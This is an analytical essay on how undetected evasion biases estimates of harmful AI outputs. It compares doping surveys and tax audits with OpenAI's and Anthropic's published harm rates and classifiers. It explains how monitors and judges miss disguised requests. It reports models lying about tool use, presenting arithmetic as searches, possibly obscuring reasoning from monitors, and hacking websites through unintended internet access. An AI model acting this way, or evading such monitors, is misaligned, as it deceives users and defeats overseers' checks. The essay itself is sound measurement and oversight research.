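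The assumption in the last row of the table is the easiest to check, because the developer can test whether experts recognise known forms of evasion. The method in that row is also the only one that samples outputs the detector passed. Manski and Molinari similarly wrote that stronger assumptions could narrow their bounds on the infection rate but that better data would be more satisfactory, and they recommended random testing.

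### Reporting a range

A useful report would begin with the number of harmful outputs that experts confirmed, which is 660 in the running example, or 750 with a second detector. It would then give a range for the total, the lowest and highest detection rates assumed in calculating it, and the reason for choosing those rates. For instance, a developer might report between 733 and 1,320 harmful outputs per million if the detector catches between 50% and 90% of them, and up to 2,200 if it catches only 30%. Readers who think a minimum of 50% is too optimistic can use the 30% figure.

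The developer shouldn't report the midpoint as a best estimate. In this example it is 1,027, which is very close to the truth, but only by coincidence, since the flags would be the same if the true figure were 750 or 1,300. A developer who wants a single figure can put a probability distribution on t′, which Stoye mentions as an option for those willing to assume more. The result will then depend heavily on that distribution, and collecting more flags won't correct a badly chosen one.

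The developer should widen the range to account for sampling error and also report that error separately. Grave harms need their own range. If the developer has no defensible floor for them, it should report the nine confirmed cases as a minimum and state that there is no upper bound.

A developer can sometimes make a decision without a full estimate of prevalence. Suppose it has committed to adding safeguards if prevalence exceeds 1,500 per million. With the flags in the running example, prevalence exceeds that level only if the detection rate t′ is below 0.44. The developer can then use its few labels and planted cases to test whether t′ could be that low.

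## How large was the undercount in fields with a second measure?

A developer that reports a range for how often its AI system produces harmful outputs can't compare that range with the true rate. Researchers can come closer to this comparison for doping and tax evasion. Some athletes evade drug tests and some taxpayers evade auditors, but researchers have also measured both offences with methods that don't rely on the usual tests and audits. These methods found much more doping and tax evasion, though researchers disagree about how much more.

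### Asking athletes without identifying them

For *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,167 competitors at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. They asked whether the athletes had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. At the time, 1% to 2% of the samples that sports authorities tested each year were positive.

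The method, randomised response, uses chance to hide what each answer means. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, whether the person was born between January and June. Otherwise the athlete answered the doping question. The researchers saw only a yes or a no and didn't know whose birthday the athlete had used, so they couldn't tell which question the athlete had answered.

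The researchers could still estimate the share of dopers because they knew how often each question should come up. Of 1,000 athletes, about 671 should get the doping question and 329 the birthday question, and about 165 of those 329 should say yes. The published estimate for the World Championships implies about 457 yes answers per 1,000. Subtracting 165 leaves 292 yes answers to the doping question, or about 44% of the 671 athletes who got it.

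The survey estimate is another adjusted count, with t = 0.836, the probability that a doper says yes, and f = 0.164, the probability that a clean athlete does. The survey's design fixes both rates in advance, so nobody has to measure them on old data, but they are correct only if athletes follow the instructions.

The survey estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Drug tests at the same events detected doping in two of 440 athletes (0.5%) and 24 of 670 (3.6%). The survey estimates are about 96 and 16 times as high.

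Those ratios overstate what the tests missed, because a test and a survey cover different periods. A test can find only what is still detectable on the day. An athlete who stopped doping months earlier could truthfully report it in the survey and still test negative, without doing anything to deceive the laboratory that day.

### Careless answers and a second survey

Some athletes may also have answered carelessly. Ulrich and colleagues noticed that the fastest respondents said yes more often. Athletes had to press "yes" twice to reach the questions, and hasty ones may have kept pressing it. When the team left out the fastest 30% or more, the doping estimates fell to 30–31% at the World Championships and 45–49% at the Pan-Arab Games. The researchers regard these as lower bounds, since dopers had reasons to refuse the survey or lie.

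Andrea Petróczi, a co-author of that study, later argued that its figures might be much too high. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) published the results of a second survey from the same two events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one admitting to doping, and reported only how many were true. The answers "0" and "5" shared a button so a doper with five true statements wouldn't stand out.

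That button helps check whether athletes followed the instructions. If they all did, one in 16 (6.25%) should press it, however many of them dope. At the World Championships, 12.8% pressed it. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that athletes who ignored the instructions picked one of the three lowest answers at random. On that assumption, 31.9% of athletes at the World Championships ignored the instructions, and the estimated prevalence of doping was 21.2% there and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games.

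They also suggested how the first survey could have overestimated doping. Some countries leave many births unrecorded, and people without an exact date often enter 1 January on forms. An athlete who thought of such a person would always get the birthday question and say yes. If 21.2% of athletes at the World Championships had really doped, about 22% of all athletes would have to have thought of such a person to produce the estimate of 43.6%. Answering at random has a much weaker effect because it only pulls the estimate towards 50%, so about 78% of athletes would have had to answer at random to produce the same estimate.

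If the birthday explanation is right, about 41% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games must have said yes because of a birthday, which is hard to believe. Athletes there also answered a question in the same format about vitamins and other supplements, which gave an estimate of 70.1% for use over the year. If 41% had said yes to that question because of a birthday, true supplement use would have been only about 33%. Yet Petróczi and colleagues report that about 37% of the athletes selected for drug tests declared supplements they had taken in just the days before the test.

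The second survey did far worse on this question, putting past-year supplement use at 8.6% when earlier studies of elite athletes had found around 70%. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes had to count the true statements in their heads and may have lost count. Athletes at the World Championships reported an average of 1.8 true statements, although the four birthday statements alone should have averaged two, so the original formula produced a negative prevalence for this survey.

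When Ulrich and colleagues allowed for statements that athletes failed to count, the same answers gave a prevalence of at least 36.7% and 39.9%. Their model fitted the data across all the questions about as well as the earlier one. They then used it to simulate answers with 55% of athletes doping. Petróczi's model also fitted those answers closely, but it estimated a prevalence of only 11.2%. A good fit therefore can't show which model is right, just as it couldn't reveal evasion that is consistent with label shift.

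| Measure | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| First survey, all answers | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| First survey, without the fastest answers | 30% to 31% | 45% to 49% |
| Second survey, Petróczi's model | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Second survey, Ulrich's model | 36.7% or more | 39.9% or more |

The gap is large at the World Championships, where even the lowest survey estimate is about 47 times the share of positive tests. Blood data also indicate a large gap. Petróczi and colleagues cite an estimate that 18% of the endurance athletes there had used blood doping, which is only one kind of doping. The gap at the Pan-Arab Games is less clear. The lowest estimate is only three times the share of positive tests, and its 95% interval extends down to 1.8%, below that share. But that estimate deserves less weight than the others because it comes from the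 survey whose estimate of supplement use was badly wrong.

### Random audits that miss hidden income

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income people fail to report, so nobody can avoid selection by filing a return that looks innocent. It samples high earners more heavily and weights the results, as in the random audits of AI outputs described earlier.

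In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) studied 105,167 of these audits from tax years 2006 to 2013. Examiners found that people had failed to report about 4% of their true income. The share was similar across most of the income distribution, then fell sharply within the top 0.1%, to 0.6% for the richest 0.01%, which taken at face value would mean that the richest Americans underreported by far the least, relative to their income.

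Other IRS records contradict this. The agency's ordinary audits, which target suspicious returns, covered about 17% of the richest 0.01% each year. In those audits alone, examiners recommended extra tax equal to 1.2% of everything the group owed, whereas the estimate from the random audits was below 0.05% for the whole group. Guyton and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may not be statistically significant, because the random sample contains few people this rich.

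More direct evidence came from a crackdown on undeclared foreign accounts that began in 2008. Thousands of taxpayers came forward through a disclosure programme, and the researchers looked up which of them the IRS had already audited at random. In 98 of those earlier audits, the examiner had checked whether the person was declaring foreign accounts properly. Examiners had flagged a problem in fewer than five of the 98.

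Those 98 audits measure how often examiners recognise a real offence, which a developer almost never knows. Even four detections out of 98 would be a rate of only 4%. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because people whom examiners caught had less reason to come forward later and so might be missing from the 98. To allow for this, Guyton and colleagues also looked at the full random sample. Examiners found undeclared accounts there much less often than taxpayers later disclosed them, and almost 7% of the richest 0.01% made such a disclosure.

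If experts auditing AI outputs were equally poor at recognising the gravest outputs that evade the detector, having them read every output would hardly improve the count. In the running example, 45 of the 50 gravest outputs evade the detector. Experts who recognised the other five and 4% of those 45 would count about seven of the 50.

Business income had a similar problem. Many wealthy Americans own firms that pay no corporate tax and pass their profits on to the owners' tax returns. Examiners in the random audits usually checked the owner's return but not the firm's, and found 4.6% of this income missing. When the IRS audited a random sample of 4,515 of these firms for 2003 and 2004, it found 19.5% missing.

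Even those audits probably missed some evasion. The missing share in the audits was only about 5% for large firms with owners in the top 0.1%, but later disclosures showed that the richest owners of large firms were especially likely to take part in a type of insurance arrangement that the IRS had identified as abusive.

### Why evasion was greatest at the top

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. This is worthwhile for someone hiding millions of dollars but not for someone hiding a few thousand. The IRS also audits the rich more often, which makes concealment more valuable to them. Dalvi and colleagues proposed a similar rule for spam.

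The doping figures fit this explanation loosely. If the first survey was right and the tested athletes were typical, tests caught about 1% of past-year dopers at the World Championships and 6% at the Pan-Arab Games. Better-funded athletes with more to gain may have evaded tests more skilfully. But Ulrich and colleagues didn't design their study to compare the two events, and two positive tests are too few to conclude much from.

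The tax evidence is stronger, though the amounts are uncertain. Examiners did not recognise all the hidden income in any random sample, so Guyton and colleagues had to assume how much wealth Americans held abroad, how much of it they hid and what it earned. They estimated hidden offshore income in 2007 at $28.7 billion, $60.3 billion or $165 billion, depending on the assumptions.

With hidden business income included, their corrections raise total unreported income by 11% to 29%. The richest 1%'s share of that income rises much more, from 11.4% to between about 20% and 44%. An estimate that is moderately wrong overall can therefore be badly wrong about the people who matter most, as in the running example.

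Researchers also disagree about what the random audits mean. DeBacker and colleagues (2020) found a similar drop at the top, which Guyton and colleagues attribute to weaker detection rather than greater honesty. An earlier version of their paper, by Reck, Guyton and colleagues, stated in general terms that random audits underestimate evasion at the top. In the 2025 version, they narrow this claim to the procedures the IRS used between 2006 and 2013, and add that random audits needn't have this weakness.

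### Estimating what examiners miss

The IRS has long known that its examiners miss things, and it corrects for this with detection-controlled estimation. The economist Jonathan Feinstein set out the method in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection* (1991). It treats every finding as the product of two probabilities and estimates them together:

P(examiner finds evasion) = P(taxpayer evades) × P(examiner detects it, given evasion).

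The method relies on some examiners finding more evasion than others. Suppose two examiners each receive 100 similar returns, where the first finds evasion in 20 and the second in 10. The second examiner is then about half as good at detecting it. If the first misses nothing, 20% of taxpayers evade.

However, the findings would be the same if 40% evaded and the two examiners detected 50% and 25% of cases. The counts show only the examiners' relative detection rates. Estimating their absolute rates requires an assumption, such as that the best examiners miss very little. That assumption fails for any kind of evasion that all examiners miss, and nearly all of them missed evasion through foreign accounts.

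The correction raises the official estimate of unreported income from about 4% of true income to 11%, which implies that examiners find only about a third of unreported income. Guyton and colleagues add further corrections for offshore and business income, and find that the method leaves great uncertainty about who earned the income that examiners miss. A developer could apply the same idea by giving random samples of outputs to several labellers and comparing how much harm each one finds, but this would also miss any harm that none of the labellers can detect.

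### Why neither ratio applies to AI outputs

Multiplying a developer's adjusted estimate by 16 or 96 would count ordinary misses twice. The estimate already allows for those misses, and the doping ratio includes them too, because it starts from raw positive tests that have not been divided by a detection rate. Part of the ratio also comes from drugs that had left the body by the time of the test, whereas a harmful text does not change while the developer keeps it.

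Even within athletics, the ratio ranges from three to 96, depending on the event and the survey. One more positive test at the World Championships would have lowered the highest value to 64.

The tax figures measure dollars instead of cases, and they depend on what examiners could see. Examiners often needed evidence that was in a foreign bank or a firm's accounts. An expert who audits AI outputs has the whole text, but may not know the user's purpose or see the rest of the project. Experts could therefore do much better than 4% on some harms and no better on others.

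A developer could not easily copy the athletes' survey either, because randomised response works badly for rare behaviour. With the athletes' version, estimating a prevalence of one in 1,000 to within 20% would take about 30 million respondents, compared with about 96,000 labels for a simple random audit. If 1% of respondents pressed "yes" without reading, the estimate would rise by 1.2 percentage points, or 12 times the true prevalence. The survey would also count users instead of outputs, and one user can produce thousands of outputs.

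AI developers could more easily copy the comparison with the 98 taxpayers. When a police investigation, a tip or a confession identifies accounts that did serious harm, a developer can look up their past outputs, have experts who know the full case label them, and calculate what share the detector flagged at the time. The result would apply only to offenders identified in these ways.

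## What do AI developers' published rates of harm measure?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish several figures on harmful or unwanted outputs, including rates in real traffic, a detection rate on invented prompts, and counts of banned accounts. None of the figures below is corrected for cases the detector or judge missed. How much this matters depends largely on whether anyone had a reason to hide the missed cases.

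### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The most detailed rates come from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers randomly sample conversations from an earlier model's ChatGPT traffic, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next response. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model, then labels that response using separate instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same judge labels the new model's responses to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

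The study measures the share of responses that fall into each of 20 categories. Some categories cover content that OpenAI prohibits, such as help with violence, and others cover failures that users rarely want, such as inventing the result of a web search. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. Williams and colleagues state that their rates best represent the remaining traffic. Users with something to hide could easily be missing from it, since anyone can open a Temporary Chat.

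GPT-5.4 provided the strictest test. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates. Some of the results, per 100,000 responses, were:

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
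| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across its forecasts of a factor of 1.5. Across three releases, the rate of some prohibited content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, while OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble before, did so in seven.

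But the main registered hypothesis failed. Williams and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The forecasts were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score. That average depends heavily on a few common failures, and the forecasts would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded.

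The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. To find out why, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. The users' messages then came from the same period as the deployment, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

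### The same judge on both sides

For violent wrongdoing, the forecast and the measured rate are identical. This suggests that the replay reproduced the harm the judge detects, but it doesn't show how much harm the judge misses. If the judge caught half of the harmful responses in both datasets, the true rate would be 31.8 per 100,000 in each, and the forecast would still equal the measured rate. The match also doesn't show how often the judge flags harmless responses. A judge that wrongly flagged 16 of every 100,000 harmless responses would produce a rate of about 16 per 100,000 even if no response were harmful.

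In the running example, the judge would flag 1,160 outputs per million in both the replayed and the real traffic, so the forecast would be perfect even though the judge missed 340 harmful outputs per million each time. Only an audit of the responses that the judge passed would reveal these misses. If the judge missed as many cases of violent wrongdoing as it caught, experts would need to read about 63,000 of those responses to find ten such cases.

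Comparing the replay's forecast with the rate measured after release can reveal that users have adapted to the model. If a prompt that got past GPT-5.2's refusals no longer works on GPT-5.4, the replay would predict a fall in harm. If users then rewrote the prompt to get past the new model's refusals, the measured rate would exceed the forecast, as long as the judge detected the new outputs.

Users who also become harder to detect have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of a reversed trend, harm rose by 30% while evasion spread. If the new model responded to old requests just as the old one did, a replay of the first quarter's conversations would forecast about 1,400 flags, but the judge would flag only 1,189 conversations in the second quarter. The forecast would seem 18% too high, which is well within the usual error, and the developer would conclude that there was less harm than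 expected.

OpenAI acknowledges several of these limits. Williams and colleagues reused graders that the company had validated for its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. They accept that the graders may be imperfect, and the reported rates include only what the graders flag. They add that replaying a single response may not capture how a user and a model adapt to each other over several turns, although simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their early estimates. OpenAI warns that the mix of conversations changes after a release, especially if users adapt to what the new model can do. It describes the method as a complement to red-teaming and adversarial evaluations.

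The search for new kinds of misbehaviour depends even more on what the judge can recognise. An automated audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, and Williams and colleagues infer that none occurs in more than about three in 100,000 responses. This assumes that the audit detects every new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour at the limit of three in 100,000 would appear about 20 times. If the audit recognised only half of the instances, the limit would double, and the audit would set no limit on a behaviour it couldn't recognise at all. The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it comes from one relatively common behaviour.

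### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting the organisers publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final responses for about 100,000 of these conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses in 19 categories, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with rates in each model's real traffic.

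The WildChat rates were typically within a factor of three of the production rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. This is a good result given that the conversations were two to three years old. The ranking of models on WildChat matched their ranking in production less well, with an average correlation of 0.57. The six categories most closely tied to AI agents had errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which offer few opportunities for agent-related failures.

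Sheahan and Carroll treat the production rates as "ground truth", but these rates also come from the judge. They measured both the production and WildChat rates with the same full set of safeguards and graders, so that the comparison would reflect the system as users encounter it. This is the right choice for testing whether WildChat can replace private data, but it also means both rates omit any kind of harm the judge can't recognise.

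People who agreed to publish their conversations had good reason to avoid asking for anything incriminating, and Sheahan and Carroll had expected such conversations to underrepresent sensitive uses. If they were right, and the judge also misses disguised requests in production, the two rates could agree because both are too low.

In a further experiment, they used an OpenAI model to judge how 15 models, including competitors' models, responded to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. When they repeated the comparison with o3, another OpenAI model, as the judge, only five of 105 pairs of models changed order, so the ranking doesn't depend much on which of the two judges they use. However, the two judges would also agree on the ranking if each missed half of every model's failures.

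### Failures that nobody hides

Developers can reasonably reply that in most of these failures, no one is trying to avoid detection. A user whose chatbot invents a search result usually didn't want it to and has no reason to disguise it. The judge may miss many such cases, but if it misses about the same share each time, a change in the rate still reflects a change in the model's behaviour.

The flagged rate of lying about tools, for example, more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted almost all of the rise. If the true rate had stayed the same, the judge would have to have caught more than three times as large a share of GPT-5.4's lies as of GPT-5.2's, or wrongly flagged about 140 more responses per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. Both seem unlikely, because the judge and its instructions didn't change. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to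 know which failures are about to become more common, and it can learn this without knowing exactly how common they are.

Even for accidental failures, the argument assumes that the judge is equally good at recognising each model's mistakes. Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen, described earlier, shows how badly this assumption can fail. It is particularly doubtful for fabricated facts, a category that covers information the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. If a new model wrote shorter or vaguer reasoning, the judge would have less evidence, and the measured rate could fall even if users received just as many false statements. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may skip steps in their reasoning or learn to obscure their intent.

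The argument is much weaker when the user wants the harmful output. Someone who asks for help with violence has a reason to make both the request and the answer look harmless. Yet OpenAI uses the same judge and the same unit to report how often its model helps with violent wrongdoing and how often it lies about tools. If both rates fell by half, readers would have good reason to think that the model had become more honest about its tools, but the fall in violent wrongdoing could equally mean that users had found outputs the judge doesn't detect.

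The rates are also a poor measure of the gravest harms. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In the running example, the gravest outputs are well above that limit, at 50 per million, or about ten in 200,000. But if the judge caught them at the rate of 0.18 calculated earlier, it would flag only about two of those ten. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily in future and correcting for the oversampling, as in the stratified audits described earlier. That would provide more harmful outputs to label, but the same judge would still have to recognise them.

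### A detection rate from synthetic prompts

For worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, Anthropic has published a detection rate instead of a prevalence. The company worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, on a classifier that separates these conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful queries in a preliminary test and raised no false alarms.

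According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, a spokesperson said the test used more than 300 prompts, which were synthetic to protect users' privacy. The classifier's overall accuracy was 96.2%, and all its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. These misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so harmful prompts made up about 73% of the test. If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11.

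Given sampling error alone, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. The test produced no false alarms on 81 prompts, but the false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The rate on ordinary traffic is probably far lower, since most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear technology, but the test can't show how much lower.

A larger test of the same kind would narrow these ranges but wouldn't show whether the rate holds in real traffic. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude and produced a list of warning signs. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the agency to generate the test cases. It then refined the classifier using the agency's feedback and repeated the cycle. The classifier and its test therefore depend on the same experts' idea of what a dangerous conversation looks like. A dangerous conversation that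 shows none of the expected signs would be hard for the classifier to detect and would probably be missing from the test.

If Anthropic estimated the prevalence of nuclear misuse by dividing its confirmed detections by 0.948, it would add only about 5% for missed cases. If the classifier caught half of the harmful conversations in real traffic, this estimate would be 47% too low. Anthropic has not published such an estimate.

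Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported that the classifier was already running on a limited amount of Claude traffic. Anthropic found this traffic "more complex and surprising" than the test data, but judged that the classifier still performed well. In one of its examples, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about the news during events in the Middle East, but a second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. In the other, the classifier flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

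The first example concerns false alarms. The second resembles a test with planted cases, and is useful because the testers weren't writing prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic describes the testers' prompts as deliberately concerning, and doesn't report what share of them the classifier caught. Its post also gives no detection rate for real users' conversations, where someone who wanted a weapon would try not to sound like a tester.

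### A search through 133 million exchanges

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. The company disclosed this in its Risk Report of August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of flags, so Anthropic later had to search the raw transcripts for misuse.

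Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

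Claude chose which transcripts to flag as high risk, so the staff's check couldn't find misuse that Claude had missed. The Next Web doesn't mention any sample of unflagged transcripts. The result also can't be expressed as a prevalence, because the 1,197 transcripts and the 133 million exchanges are different units.

A random sample would have been of limited use for harm this rare. To be 95% confident that the 133 million exchanges contained at most 100 harmful ones, staff would have had to read about four million and find none. Searching with a model was therefore sensible, but the conclusion depends on the model's detection rate on this material. If Anthropic knows which contractors were assigned to red-team biological risks, it can estimate part of that rate by calculating what share of their transcripts Claude flagged.

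Some of the red-teaming transcripts could also be real misuse. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's transcripts would look like red-teaming. If the 30 that staff read came from the 378 and all were innocent, up to 34 of the 378 could still be real misuse, at 95% confidence. Reading the rest might not show which ones are, because a tester and someone who plans to use the answer can ask the same question about a pathogen.

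Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is sceptical of the argument that the company's automated monitoring would detect serious misbehaviour by its models. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review that it began after events at OpenAI.

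### Counts of bans and reports

The largest published numbers are counts of enforcement actions. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. A banned account may have produced thousands of harmful outputs or none. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons other than harmful outputs, such as use from a country it doesn't serve. The page doesn't give the total number of accounts, so readers can't calculate what share Anthropic banned.

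Counts like this rise with a developer's detection effort as well as with the amount of harm. In the running example, experts confirm 660 harmful outputs per million when the detection rate is 0.66. If the developer raised that rate to 0.80, the count would rise to 800, though there would still be 1,000 harmful outputs per million, and more evasion would lower the count.

The appeal figures suggest that Anthropic's enforcement changed. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 and overturned 42,000. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%, which an increase in misuse alone wouldn't explain. This share isn't a false-positive rate, because it covers only people who chose to appeal, and there was about one appeal for every 29 bans in the first half of 2026.

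Anthropic's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse material, show how a count depends on the method of detection. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that can recognise images nobody has catalogued. Without the classifier, Anthropic would have made about 2,000 fewer reports for the same amount of abuse material. These tools check files that users upload, so the reports don't measure how often Claude produces harmful outputs. The previous half-year's figure of 5,005 counts pieces of content instead of reports, so comparing it with the 2026 figure doesn't reveal a trend.

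Counts of disrupted operations are even harder to interpret, because Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 presents selected cases. All these counts are useful as minimums, because each correct ban or report reflects a real violation. To estimate the prevalence of harmful use from its bans, Anthropic would need to publish the number of active accounts, separate bans for harmful use from other bans, and have experts examine a random sample of the accounts it didn't ban.
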